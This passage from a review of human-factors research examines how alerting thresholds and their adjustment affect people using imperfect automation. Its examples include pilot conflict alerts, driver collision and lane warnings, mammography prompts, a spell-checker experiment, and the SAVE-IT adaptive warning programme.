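Students with low attentional control let the machine answer about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those with high attentional control. This difference would make sense if people know their own weaknesses, but it was not statistically reliable. Both groups avoided splitting the work with the machine, perhaps because it meant following one procedure for the left side and another for the right.

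Personality may also affect the choice. In the experiment by Kidwell and colleagues, highly extraverted people chose the highest level of automation, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted people chose a medium level, at which it acted only with their consent. Ruff and Calhoun call the correlation very strong.

However, experiments in this laboratory were small, and an earlier one that linked personality to performance had only 12 participants. With so few people, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to reach statistical significance, so any significant correlation will look strong. When researchers compare five personality traits with many measures of performance, some correlations will reach significance by chance alone.

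The correlation also doesn't show whether people's choices suited them. If extraversion does influence the choice, two operators with the same workload and ability could get different amounts of help for reasons unrelated to the task.

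## Experiments with alerting thresholds fixed by designers or set by users

Researchers have studied how people cope with imperfect alerts by fixing the alerting threshold at different points. They have also let users set the threshold and compared those settings with the best ones.

### False alarms against misses

Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to hold a cursor on a target with a joystick, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small display of nearby traffic. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would come within three miles of their own. An imperfect alert helped them find these conflicts. For one group of 12 pilots, it gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts in each run of 80 aircraft. For another 12, the researchers lowered the alerting threshold, which produced 16 false alarms and 4 misses per run.

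The pilots with the lower threshold did better at both tasks. Their d-prime for telling conflicts from harmless aircraft was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the other group, and their tracking error was 11 per cent smaller. Wickens and Colcombe had expected that fewer misses would improve tracking because pilots would rely more on the alert's silence, and that extra false alarms would slow responses because pilots would comply less with the alerts. Pilots with the lower threshold did respond about a second more slowly in some conditions, but there was no significant difference overall.

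The gain in detecting conflicts is surprisingly large, since the alert's own d-prime was only about 1.3 at the higher threshold and 1.5 at the lower one. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who responded later had more time to see a conflict develop, but admit that much of the gain remains unexplained. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so some of the gain may reflect differences between the pilots.

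The experiment also favoured a low threshold because more than half of the aircraft were on a conflict course. Lowering the threshold therefore reduced the share of alerts that were correct only from 78 to 72 per cent, while the share of silences that were correct rose from 71 to 82 per cent. Where conflicts are rare, far more of the alerts would be false, and Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about even lower thresholds.

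*An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) found that drivers in a simulator did best with the higher of two warning thresholds. They were paid for making safe overtaking decisions, and a warning sounded when the probability that the gap was too small exceeded the threshold. The lower threshold, which would be best if the machine decided alone, missed no dangerous gaps but gave frequent false alarms. The higher threshold, which theory recommends for the driver and the machine as a team, missed some dangerous gaps but gave no false alarms. The lower threshold was still better than no warnings, although four of the ten drivers sometimes ignored its warnings and made risky attempts to overtake.

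A lower threshold helped the pilots, while a higher one helped the drivers. The pilots had a second task, so it was useful to be able to trust that no alert meant no problem. The drivers had only one decision to make and presumably checked the gap themselves first, so a missed warning did less harm. This fits Sorkin and Woods's argument that the best threshold depends on what else the person is doing.

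A designer can also avoid choosing a single threshold by adding a "maybe" level between silence and a full alert. Wickens and Colcombe tried this with an amber border or a spoken "traffic, traffic" for aircraft that would pass three or four miles away. The extra level brought no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7 per cent larger with three levels than with two.

### Needless warnings that drivers understand

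Some needless alerts do less harm than others. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) distinguish a *false* alarm, which sounds for no reason the driver can see, from an *unnecessary* one, which responds to something real that turns out to be harmless. Their 64 drivers spent 27 minutes on a simulated town road and met the same 17 events. Twelve events were harmless, such as a parked car straightening up, and five required the driver to brake or steer.

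One group of 16 drivers had no warnings, and the other three groups each had a different warning system. The accurate system warned only of the five dangerous events. The second also warned at each of the 12 harmless events. The third warned of the five dangerous events and also gave 12 warnings at points on the road where nothing was happening.

| Measure | Accurate | With unnecessary alarms | With false alarms |
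|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the drive | 5 | 17 | 17 |
| Share of warnings that were correct | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Needless warnings after which drivers braked | none given | 82% | 35% |
| Drivers' trust in the system, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Drivers trusted the system with false alarms significantly less than either of the others. The difference in braking after needless warnings is less informative, because many drivers would have slowed for a car ahead anyway. The dangerous events are a better test because all three systems sounded during them. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had received false alarms slowed down less than drivers with the other two systems and swerved more. Lees and Lee infer that these drivers ignored the warning at first and then had no time to brake.

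Both imperfect systems had the same positive predictive value, so this figure alone is not enough to predict how people will treat an alert. Their response also depends on what the needless alerts are about. If the machine estimates danger soundly, lowering the threshold should mainly add warnings about situations that were nearly dangerous, which drivers can understand. A faulty sensor adds warnings that make no sense to drivers, and raising the threshold may not remove them.

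The experiment cannot show which system is safest. Collisions were rare and spread fairly evenly across the groups, and the systems made no difference in the last event, when a parked car pulled out without notice. The dangerous events were more severe versions of the harmless ones, so the unnecessary alarms may have given drivers practice in braking for the dangerous events. The drivers heard about one warning per mile, while a field test that Lees and Lee cite recorded one per hundred miles. Half an hour is too short to show whether people would tire of unnecessary alarms in daily use.

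### Too many prompts on a mammogram

False alerts can also cause people to miss things that the machine has not marked. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) had seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms once without help and four times with software that marked either 90 or 50 per cent of the abnormalities and made either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

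The radiologists did significantly better with the software than without it when it marked 90 per cent of the abnormalities and made few false marks. Their accuracy fell as the software became less accurate. Less accurate marking also led them to miss more abnormalities in unmarked areas, and according to Gadala and colleagues, radiologists sometimes did better without the software.

Zheng and colleagues varied the quality of the detector as well as the threshold. Software that finds 90 per cent of abnormalities with few false marks is a better detector than software that finds half of them with many. Changing only the threshold would mean choosing between 90 per cent with many false marks and 50 per cent with few, and the main findings do not depend on that comparison. These findings do show that the harms of a low threshold include missed cases as well as wasted time.

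The doctoral thesis *Automation Bias* (Gadala, 2017) lists possible reasons. Checking false marks takes time and attention from the rest of the image. A radiologist may also come to treat unmarked areas as clear, because the software marks so much that the absence of a mark seems more informative than a mark. The thesis quotes a calculation by Khoo and others that readers in a screening programme would have to dismiss 180 false marks for every true one.

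Marks may also change how willing radiologists are to suspect cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without software that made an average of 2.8 marks per case. The cancers were difficult ones that earlier screening had not caught. With the software, the radiologists identified more of the cancers (42 per cent instead of 32 per cent) but also recalled more of the cases without cancer (24 per cent instead of 17 per cent). These figures correspond to a d-prime of about 0.5 both with and without the software. The software apparently led the radiologists to lower their threshold without making them better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

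### Whether users set thresholds well

The first experiment on letting users set the threshold themselves, by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen in 1998, compared people who adjusted a warning threshold with people whose system set the best threshold automatically. Botzer and colleagues report that the two groups performed almost equally well, even though those who set their own threshold moved it in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time.

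Both results can be true because a small error near the best threshold adds very little to the loss. In the factory inspection described earlier, with a d-prime of 2 and heavily penalised misses, the best threshold was a ln β of 0.9, where the loss was about 8,370 points per 1,000 products. If an inspector wrongly lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, the loss rises from about 8,400 to about 8,570 points, which is only 2 per cent above the minimum. A much larger error, such as a setting of 2.6, greatly increases the loss. The number of adjustments in the wrong direction is therefore a poor measure of performance unless we also know how far people moved the threshold and where they started.

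Being able to choose the threshold may itself benefit users. In *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, Wiczorek and Zirk (2019) used a simulated computer security task to compare a warning system with a fixed low threshold and one with a threshold that users could adjust. People who could adjust the threshold trusted the system more, perceived a lower workload, obeyed more of its alarms and performed better.

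Participants who set their own threshold generally preferred high ones, so they probably heard fewer false alarms than the people with the fixed low threshold. Their better results may have come from hearing fewer false alarms rather than from having a choice. A yoked design, like the one Ruff and colleagues recommended for levels of automation, would separate the two explanations. Wiczorek and Zirk also found that people who took more financial risks chose higher thresholds, so temperament may affect the choice of threshold as well as the choice of automation level.

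An experiment on forecasting software comes closer to the yoked comparison. According to Botzer and colleagues, Lawrence and others let some users choose the forecasting model and how the software displayed information. Those who chose accurate models did better than people who were assigned the same models. But others chose poor models, and overall, having a choice made people more satisfied without improving their forecasts.

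### Setting the threshold with different information

Botzer and colleagues tested whether better information would help people choose a threshold. They told students how common faults were and what each mistake cost. The students set the threshold of an alert that turned red for a suspected fault and green otherwise. They never saw the products, so the alert was their only evidence. They could change the threshold after every ten products in a batch of 40.

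One group received no further information. A second group saw the alert's hit and false-alarm rates at each setting they tried, and a third saw the alert's predictive values for red and green signals.

The first experiment had 72 students and combined two fault rates, 15 and 85 per cent, with two sets of costs. When the more expensive mistake changed from misses to false alarms, students should have raised ln β by about 1.7, but on average they raised it by less than 0.5. None of the displays significantly changed this.

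The students responded better to the fault rate. When it rose from 15 to 85 per cent, the best threshold fell by 3.5, and students lowered theirs by 1.9 on average. Those who saw predictive values lowered it by about 3.6, almost exactly the right amount, while those who saw hit and false-alarm rates lowered it by only about 1.2.

People move a threshold in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call *sluggish beta*. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people who receive an alert and then judge the evidence themselves also shift their standard of evidence in the direction the alert indicates, but by less than they should.

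Better settings led to better scores. Students lost an average of 8.7 points per product when given predictive values, 9.9 when given hit and false-alarm rates, and 11.8 when given no extra information. Only the difference between predictive values and no extra information was significant. In the second experiment, which had 57 students, the average losses were 7.5, 9.5 and 12.8 points, respectively, and both kinds of information were significantly better than none.

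These losses are large. In the first experiment, a student who ignored the alert and gave whichever single answer was better for each batch would have lost 12.75 points per product, only slightly more than the students with no extra information lost. With the best thresholds, and a detector as good as the reported rates imply (a d-prime of about 2.5), the loss would have been about 5 points. Poor settings caused only part of the loss. Students also went against the alert in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, although they had no other information.

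The second experiment compared fault rates and costs more cleanly. It began with a situation in which the best threshold was high, then changed either the fault rate or the costs so that the best threshold fell by the same amount. The table gives average settings as ln β.

| Situation | Best setting | Students who saw predictive values | Students who saw hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
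| 30% faulty, false alarms cost more | 1.72 | 1.30 | 0.51 |
| 85% faulty, same costs | −0.86 | −1.61 | −0.34 |
| 30% faulty, misses cost more | −0.86 | 0.39 | −0.41 |

Students who saw predictive values lowered the threshold by 2.9 when faults became common, slightly more than necessary, but by only 0.9 when the penalty for misses became large. Students who saw hit and false-alarm rates lowered it by about 0.9 in both cases, a third of the necessary amount.

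### Aiming for 95 per cent

The students' accounts help to explain this. Many looked for a setting at which they could be about 95 per cent sure of one outcome and about 85 per cent sure of the other. The average settings fit this rule, though the lower figure was sometimes nearer 80 per cent. For instance, when 15 per cent of products were faulty, students who saw predictive values chose settings at which a green signal was right 95 per cent of the time and a red one a little over 80 per cent, whatever the mistakes cost.

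This rule works when the best threshold depends mainly on the fault rate, because predictive values change with the fault rate, but it fails when people would have to tolerate many wrong alerts at the best threshold. In the last row of the table, about 31 per cent of red signals would have been wrong at the best setting. Students chose a setting at which only 18 per cent were wrong, and so missed more faults.

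The rule would do most harm where events are very rare, as they are for most safety alarms. If one product in a thousand is faulty, a detector with a d-prime of 2.5 can make 80 per cent of its alerts correct only with a threshold so high that it catches about 4 per cent of the faults. Botzer and colleagues did not test events this rare, and they limit their advice about predictive values to events that are not very rare. The danger is plausible, because Meyer and Sheridan also point to users' strong reaction to false alarms as an obstacle to good settings. However, people might give up the rule if it obviously made an alarm useless.

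The habit may also be less common outside this group. The participants were industrial engineering students who had taken statistics courses, where 95 per cent is the usual standard of confidence, though none of them mentioned that standard as a reason. Botzer and colleagues recommend that designers calculate thresholds and set them automatically where possible. Where it isn't, they think users can still make useful adjustments, because users usually know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

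### Matching the threshold to the user

Botzer and colleagues could calculate the best setting because the students had no evidence of their own. Most users have some evidence, and they differ in how well they use it. Gadala and colleagues therefore asked whether people of different ability need different thresholds, and whether this depends on the difficulty of the task.

Earlier research gave them reason to expect this. In breast screening, Povyakalo and others had found that computer prompts helped less able readers most, mainly with the easier cancers, while the most able readers did worse on difficult ones. Gadala and colleagues suggest this is because an able reader who hesitates over a difficult cancer may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is there. A less able reader would have missed that cancer anyway, so the missing prompt does no further harm.

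Gadala and colleagues used spelling for their experiment because it is easy to test. Forty-seven people, most of them students, each corrected four passages of about 650 words with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted suspicious words in red but suggested no corrections. They edited one easy and one difficult passage with a sensitive setting, and another of each with a less sensitive one. The researchers presented the settings as two different tools and warned that neither was fully accurate.

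| Per passage | Easy, sensitive | Easy, strict | Difficult, sensitive | Difficult, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 13 | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| Misspelled words highlighted | 13 | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Correct words highlighted | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Average errors left after editing | 6.8 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 12.0 |

The tool made the same number of mistakes at both settings, 9 in an easy passage and 12 in a difficult one. Only the balance between misses and false alarms differed. The setting made little difference for the group as a whole, but Gadala and colleagues also divided people by how many errors they left in the four passages. In easy passages, the abler half made 30 per cent fewer errors with the sensitive setting than with the strict one (p = 0.002), while the less able half did better with the strict setting.

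The pattern changed in difficult passages, where the less able half of participants did better with the sensitive setting and the setting made almost no difference to the more able half. Gadala and colleagues suggest that some words were so difficult that even good spellers didn't know what to do when the tool correctly highlighted them.

### How strong the evidence is

Gadala and colleagues tested two claims. The simpler one is that the better threshold depends on a person's ability. They measured ability in two ways, by the errors left in the passages and by a separate dictation of 30 words. They also counted errors in two ways, depending on whether a person had to correct a misspelling or only notice it. They analysed easy and difficult passages separately, which made eight tests, and only one was significant (p = 0.040). If ability made no difference and the tests were independent, the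 chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three. The tests overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower, but the evidence is still weak.

The significant result also relied on the measure of ability taken from the passages themselves. A person who happened to do badly on the easy passage with the sensitive setting would therefore look both less able and badly suited to that setting. Chance low scores with the strict setting would have the opposite effect, but scores varied more with the sensitive setting, so the effects might not cancel out. Measuring ability with the dictation test avoids this problem, and the result for easy passages was then not significant (p = 0.098).

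The other claim, that the better threshold depends on ability and difficulty together, has firmer support. Three of the four tests were significant (p = 0.013, 0.037 and 0.038), including both that used dictation, and the fourth was close (p = 0.052). The four tests are not independent, because they analyse the same people's edits and the two ways of counting errors gave nearly identical totals.

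Gadala and colleagues also had not predicted a direction. Their theory allowed effects either way, so any clear pattern would have supported it. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that the right threshold can vary between people and tasks than that able people need sensitive alerts. The 30 per cent figure comes from the comparison where the difference stood out most, and such figures tend to shrink when researchers repeat an experiment.

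The spell-checker's threshold was somewhat artificial too. Five of the six misspellings that the strict setting missed in each easy passage were words such as "there" in place of "their". The result may depend on how well people notice that kind of mistake without help and, with only two passages at each level of difficulty, on the passages used. The analysis also counted missing a misspelling and changing a correct word to a wrong one as equally bad. In a task where one mistake was much worse than the other, a different setting might be better for the same person.

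### Why asking users may not help

At the end, Gadala and colleagues asked people which of the two tools they preferred. Thirty-five had a preference, but they were not significantly more likely to prefer the tool with which they had made fewer errors. Good spellers were no better at choosing that tool than poor spellers, and people for whom the setting made a large difference were no better at it than those for whom it made a small difference.

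With 35 participants, the result would have been significant only if at least 24 preferred their better setting, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to choose well. Participants also gave their preference afterwards and never saw their scores. People who could try both settings and see their results might choose better, though Gadala and colleagues note that research has not conclusively shown that such feedback works.

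After the kind of trials that Gadala and colleagues recommend, a trucking company could use a rule to set each driver's collision alert threshold, but it would need a suitable measure of ability. In the spelling experiment, people who did well in dictation corrected more misspellings but were no better at leaving correct words alone. A test of how well drivers notice hazards might likewise fail to predict how they react to a false alarm.

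## Experiments in which the alerting threshold adjusts itself

A driver who glances at the radio needs an earlier collision warning than one who is watching the road, but only for a second or two. No user could reset a threshold that often, so some researchers have had the warning system adjust it based on how fast the driver reacts or where the driver is looking.

The formula for the best threshold supports both kinds of change. A warning helps a driver who is looking away or reacts slowly more than it helps one who would brake anyway, so weaker evidence should be enough to trigger it for the first driver.

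### Too early for one driver, too late for another

Jamson, Lai and Carsten (2008), in *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system*, used a standard formula for the moment at which a warning should sound. The car's software repeatedly calculates a warning distance and sounds the alarm if the gap to the car ahead is shorter:

warning distance = (driver's speed × assumed reaction time) + (driver's speed² / (2 × driver's assumed braking)) − (speed of car ahead² / (2 × its assumed braking)).

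The first term is how far the driver travels before starting to brake. The other two give the difference between the two cars' braking distances, and they cancel if both cars are travelling at 80 kilometres an hour and brake equally hard. The warning then sounds when the gap is less than 33 metres for an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds, 67 metres for 3 seconds, and 11 metres for half a second. A longer assumed reaction time therefore works as a lower alerting threshold.

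Smith, Witt and colleagues explain in *Adapting Collision Warnings to Real-Time Estimates of Driver Distraction* why no single assumed reaction time works well. In driving simulators, distracted drivers often take more than 3 seconds to brake when the car ahead stops unexpectedly, while alert drivers on test tracks have taken less than one second. A system designed for 3 seconds would sound far too often. When two cars travel at the same speed, the formula triggers a warning whenever the gap between them, in seconds, is shorter than the assumed reaction time, and half of the drivers in Jamson and colleagues' experiment chose to follow less than 1.85 seconds behind. A system designed for one second would warn distracted drivers too late. Without information about the driver's state, designers therefore settle on about 1.5 seconds, which suits neither group well.

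Drivers notice the compromise. In a US field test, 96 people each drove a car with a fixed collision warning for four weeks, then reviewed alerts from their own trips. They rated as useful 53 per cent of the alerts in which the car ahead had stayed in their lane throughout, 33 per cent of those in which one of the cars had been leaving or entering the lane, and 14 per cent of those in which the object had never been in the lane. About a third of the drivers would have switched the system off if they could.

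Late warnings also cause problems. According to earlier work that Jamson and colleagues cite, drivers who have already decided to brake when the alarm sounds trust it less the next time, and warnings that leave too little time to react can lead to more collisions than no warnings.

### Fitting the warning to a driver's reaction time

Jamson and colleagues replaced the fixed reaction time of 1.5 seconds with each driver's own, which they measured beforehand in six braking events. The average was 0.97 seconds. Forty-five drivers then followed a car along 35 kilometres of simulated rural road three times, once without warnings, once with the fixed warning and once with the one based on their own reaction time. They did not know which of the two warnings was on. The car ahead braked six times in each drive, and near the end a parked vehicle unexpectedly pulled out in front of the driver.

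The parked vehicle gave the clearest results. On average, drivers came within 1.11 seconds of it without warnings, 1.66 seconds with the fixed warning and 1.45 seconds with the fitted one. Both warnings were significantly better than none but did not differ significantly from each other. Jamson and colleagues conclude that both reduced the likelihood of a crash to a similar extent, though they base this on distances and braking times rather than on crashes.

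Drivers thought that both systems warned too early, rating the fixed warning 0.78 and the fitted one 0.23 on a scale from 0 (just right) to 2. People who scored high on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and risks were more satisfied with the fitted warning and trusted it more, while those with low scores rated the two about equally. Drivers who followed closely also braked soonest with the fitted warning. Jamson and colleagues regard this as the main benefit, because aggressive drivers have more rear-end collisions and are the most likely to reject a warning that irritates them.

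However, the fitted warning also came later. For a driver with the average reaction time, the assumed reaction time fell by half a second, which at 80 kilometres an hour shortens the warning distance by about 12 metres, so drivers who follow closely would hear far fewer alarms. The drivers might have been just as happy with a fixed setting of 0.97 seconds for everyone, but the experiment did not include one. The preference among drivers with fast reactions could be due to either the fitting or the later timing, because the fitted system delayed their warnings the most.

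Drivers would also probably react more slowly in an emergency than they did when they were measured. Jamson and colleagues timed the movement from the accelerator to the brake, which leaves out the time a driver needs to notice the danger. The drivers were also following closely behind a car they had already seen brake several times. Jamson and colleagues recognise that a system adjusted to measured reaction times depends on drivers continuing to react that fast. They suggest that a real car could keep measuring, using its radar to detect when the vehicle ahead brakes and timing the driver's response.

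The experiment was part of a European programme called AIDE, which also tried adapting warnings to distraction and to the weather. Smith and colleagues describe the programme's results as mixed for most types of adaptation. They suspect the warnings were too sensitive to begin with, since drivers with both collision and lane warnings received about 70 alerts an hour.

### Fitting the warning to where the driver is looking

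The same driver may react in under a second while watching the road and in three seconds while looking at a phone. A threshold based on the driver's usual reaction time will be wrong in one of these situations. The US programme SAVE-IT therefore tried to measure distraction. It ran for five years with about $3 million from the federal road safety agency and $2.4 million from Delphi, the car-parts company that led it (Smith, Witt and Bakowski, 2008, *SAVE-IT Summary and Benefits Estimation*).

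Recordings of real crashes suggested that it was right to measure whether drivers were looking at the road. In a study that filmed everyday driving, 15 drivers hit the vehicle ahead, and 11 of them had their eyes off the road just before or as the trouble began.

*Adaptive Safety Warning Countermeasures* (Smith, Bakowski and Witt, 2008) compared four ways of using such a measurement. Two change the alerting threshold, and two change only the form of the alert.

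| Strategy | Driver looking ahead | Driver looking away | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Later alert | Earlier alert | Threshold |
| Suppression | No alert | Normal alert | Threshold |
| Stimulus | Milder alert, such as a flash without a tone | Stronger alert | Form |
| Location | Normal alert | Extra symbol where the driver is looking | Form |

Suppression is an extreme change of threshold, like the silencing of the airliner fire bell during takeoff.

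The form of an alert can matter as much as its timing, so researchers cannot tell which one helped if an experiment changes both. Distracted drivers took 1.51 seconds to release the accelerator when a warning symbol also appeared on the centre console, where they were looking, and 1.36 seconds when it did not, but the difference was not significant. Smith and colleagues suggest that the symbol kept drivers' eyes on the console. Removing the tone for attentive drivers did no measurable harm in the simulator, but drivers on real roads found it inconsistent that the same warning only sometimes came with a sound.

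An early simulator experiment with 24 drivers tested the timing, suppression and stimulus strategies. Half of the drivers had a task that took their eyes off the road, and the other half had a purely mental task. The software treated drivers as distracted whenever they had a task, rather than measuring their distraction. Drivers with the visual task found the adaptive collision warnings more effective, more useful, more trustworthy and less annoying than those with the mental task. Mental distraction is also harder for a camera to detect, so the programme stopped trying to adapt to it.

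The clearest evidence for changing the timing comes from a later experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which each driver faced only one emergency. They used this design because people react very differently once they have been surprised. In earlier work, undistracted drivers responded 1.32 seconds sooner the second time the car ahead braked hard. The drivers in Jamson and colleagues' experiment met the parked vehicle three times, so they may have been ready for it by the end.

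Nineteen distracted drivers received a warning either half a second or one and a half seconds after the car ahead began to brake. Those warned one second earlier braked about 0.85 seconds sooner, after 2.26 seconds rather than 3.11. None of the nine drivers with the early warning crashed, while two of the ten with the later warning did.

### Whether attentive drivers need a warning

Delaying or suppressing alerts for drivers who are looking ahead is safe only if those drivers don't need them. The main part of the same experiment tested whether they do. The car ahead braked hard while drivers were either reading instructions on the console or watching the road. Some had no warning, some saw a red flash on the windscreen, and some saw the flash and heard a tone.

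Warnings greatly reduced crashes among the distracted drivers. Fifteen out of 20 crashed without a warning, 9 out of 20 with the flash, and 3 out of 17 with the flash and tone. About 15 per cent of the attentive drivers crashed, and warnings did not significantly change their crash rate or reaction time. Smith and colleagues conclude that suppressing the warning for attentive drivers is unlikely to compromise safety.

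But the experiment was too small to establish that. Three of the 19 attentive drivers who had no warning crashed. Even if none of 20 comparable drivers with warnings had crashed, the difference would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.11). An earlier simulator experiment by Lee and others did find that warnings helped attentive drivers, who crashed 14 per cent of the time without them and never with them. Smith and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Lee's simulator had a less sharp picture, which made it harder to see the car ahead slowing, and because its warnings came earlier. Neither explanation is reassuring for real driving, where rain or low sun can make a braking car hard to see.

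The early experiment with 24 drivers also gives reason to doubt the value of suppressing alerts for attentive drivers. Attentive drivers whose alerts were suppressed responded to hard braking more slowly than distracted drivers who received them. The warning had more than made up for the distraction, which suggests it could have helped the attentive drivers as well.

The case for suppressing alerts is stronger for lane departure warnings, which sound when a car drifts over a lane marking. Smith and colleagues simulated a gust of wind that pushed the car sideways. Attentive drivers without a warning began to correct their steering after 0.67 seconds and moved less than half a metre from the centre of the lane. Many did not notice that anything had happened. A warning could hardly have improved their response, though there were only ten attentive drivers and none was drowsy.

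### The design that SAVE-IT chose

Smith, Bakowski and colleagues (2008), in *Data Fusion for Distraction Mitigation and Safety Warning Countermeasures*, describe the system the programme finally put into a car. A camera on the steering column detected which way the driver's head was turned. The software then changed the reaction time it assumed when calculating the collision warning.

The table applies this to a car closing on a slower vehicle at 10 metres a second. The distances assume that the slower vehicle keeps a steady speed and that the driver, after reacting, brakes at half the acceleration of gravity.

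| Driver's head | Assumed reaction time | Gap at which the warning sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Facing forward | 0.5 seconds | 15 metres |
| Just turned away | 1.5 seconds | 25 metres |
| Turned away for 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 35 metres |
| Turned away for 2 seconds or more | 3.5 seconds | 45 metres |
| Any direction, with the fixed system | 2.5 seconds | 35 metres |

A driver who is facing forward almost always brakes or steers before the gap shrinks to 15 metres, and so rarely hears a warning. Smith and colleagues chose a very late warning over none because a driver can face the road while drowsy or deep in thought. In the filming study, two of the 15 drivers who hit the vehicle ahead seemed to be daydreaming.

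For lane departures, the system suppressed the alert entirely if the driver's head had faced forward at any time in the previous two seconds. Drivers usually check a mirror before changing lanes, so a system that responded to every brief turn of the head would have sounded during many intentional lane changes.

The programme had also tried an alert that sounded when drivers looked away from the road for too long, but dropped it after road tests. The camera often missed quick glances back at the road when drivers moved only their eyes, so it counted several short glances away as one long one. The alert then often sounded just as the driver looked back at the road.

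### Fewer alerts on real roads

Two groups tested the finished system on public roads. Smith and colleagues had 14 Delphi employees try the collision warning and another 14 try the lane warning. Each participant spent half the drive in the fixed mode and half in the adaptive mode. LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues (2008), in *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype*, recruited 12 members of the public, who used both warnings over a total of about 2,000 miles.

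| Test | Alerts per 1,000 miles, fixed | Alerts per 1,000 miles, adaptive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning, Delphi employees | 75 | 22 | 70% |
| Lane warning, Delphi employees | 78 | 4 | 95% |
| Collision warning, public | 60 | 24 | 60% |
| Lane warning, public | 90 | 10 | 88% |

Ten of the Delphi employees preferred the adaptive collision warning and three preferred the fixed one (p = 0.052). For the lane warning, 12 preferred the adaptive mode and two the fixed mode (p = 0.008). Almost all who preferred the adaptive modes said their main reason was that they got fewer alerts. But the employees knew which mode was on, and the researchers had explained why the adaptive modes would give fewer alerts. When LeBlanc and colleagues asked members of the public directly, they found no clear preference, although the answers to more detailed questions favoured the adaptive warnings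 more often than the fixed ones.

The reduction in collision alerts looks large partly because Smith and colleagues had made the fixed system unusually sensitive, so that drivers would hear some alerts in a few hours of driving. In the earlier field test with 96 drivers, an ordinary fixed system gave 14 alerts per 1,000 miles when people controlled their own speed. That is fewer than either group received from the adaptive system, although the routes and equipment differed.

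Fewer alerts are an improvement only if the remaining ones are those drivers need. The employees rated each collision alert on a five-point scale. Alerts in the adaptive mode were significantly less annoying than those in the fixed mode (1.8, compared with 2.5), but their average usefulness rating was 2.1, compared with 2.6, a difference that was not significant. These ratings give no sign that using the camera preserved the useful alerts in particular. In both modes, drivers said they had hardly needed the alerts to avoid a collision.

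A fixed system with a higher threshold might therefore have pleased them just as much, but neither group tested one. The employees' drives were also a poor test of the earlier warnings that the adaptive system gives distracted drivers, because the researchers gave drivers no distracting tasks and nobody came close to crashing. The evidence that earlier warnings help comes mainly from the simulator. More tentative evidence comes from a closed test track, where LeBlanc and colleagues surprised drivers with a braking target and found that the system may give inattentive drivers more time to respond.

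### When the camera is wrong

The camera measured the direction of the head, but people can move their eyes without moving their heads. LeBlanc and colleagues describe two kinds of error that result. The system could treat an attentive driver as distracted and give an unnecessary alert, which happened mainly when drivers turned their heads back and forth and the camera lost track. It could also treat a distracted driver as attentive and delay an alert that the driver needed. LeBlanc and colleagues consider delayed alerts the greater danger and think some were inevitable with the technology of the time.

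A driver who is facing forward but reading a message on a phone held near the steering wheel might need 3 seconds to react. According to the table of warning distances, the adaptive system does not warn this driver until the gap is 15 metres, 1.5 seconds before impact. The driver hits the vehicle ahead without braking, at a closing speed of 10 metres a second. The simpler fixed system that it replaces warns at 35 metres, so the driver has time to brake a little and hits the vehicle at about 7 metres a second.

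Drowsy drivers are another problem for the lane warning. A driver who is falling asleep may drift out of the lane while facing straight ahead, and the system would then suppress the alert. LeBlanc and colleagues advise adding a separate drowsiness detector.

A system that rarely alerts drivers also gives them little chance to learn whether it works. Eleven of the 14 Delphi employees received no lane alerts in the adaptive mode, and several asked whether the system was on. Some employees misunderstood the modes even after training. Thirteen of the 14 who tried the collision warning agreed that the training had made the difference between the modes clear, but four then gave explanations that were at least partly wrong.

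### Drivers who know that the system covers for them

The SAVE-IT road tests measured how drivers felt about an adaptive warning after a few hours with it. They could not show whether drivers would pay less attention knowing that the car would warn them earlier if they looked away. Drivers looked away more when a car took over the steering during distraction, and the same behavioural adaptation could happen with warnings.

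*Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance* (Reinmüller, 2019), a doctoral thesis in Germany, reports three studies of adaptive warnings. The first adjusted warning signals to whether the driver was talking with a passenger, and examined what happened when the adjustment failed and whether it mattered that people knew about it. The second used a driving simulator and a collision warning that changed form when the driver was distracted. The third used software that detected distraction as it happened, and looked for riskier driving and greater involvement in a second task.

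Together, the studies suggest that drivers generally accept adaptive collision warnings and that these can offset some of the effects of distraction. But drivers who explicitly knew how the system worked came to depend on it, and their performance and safety clearly suffered when it didn't give them the strong support they expected. Expecting to use an adaptive warning could by itself make people drive worse.

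The results on failures apply only indirectly to thresholds, because a failure in the second study meant that a distracted driver received the wrong form of warning, not a late one. A late warning could do more harm, because it leaves less time to recover, or less harm, because drivers may not form precise expectations about timing. In the early SAVE-IT experiment, only a quarter of the visually distracted drivers said they noticed the timing changing.

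Designers face a dilemma over how much to tell drivers about an adaptive warning system. SAVE-IT drivers who did not understand the adaptive warning thought it was faulty when it stayed silent. In Reinmüller's studies, explicit knowledge of how the system worked led people to rely on it. A designer could tell drivers that the system reduces needless alerts without telling them that it warns them earlier when they look away. But drivers might still work this out over months of use, and withholding it would leave them less able to judge when the system could fail.

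### Whether drivers could still be safer overall

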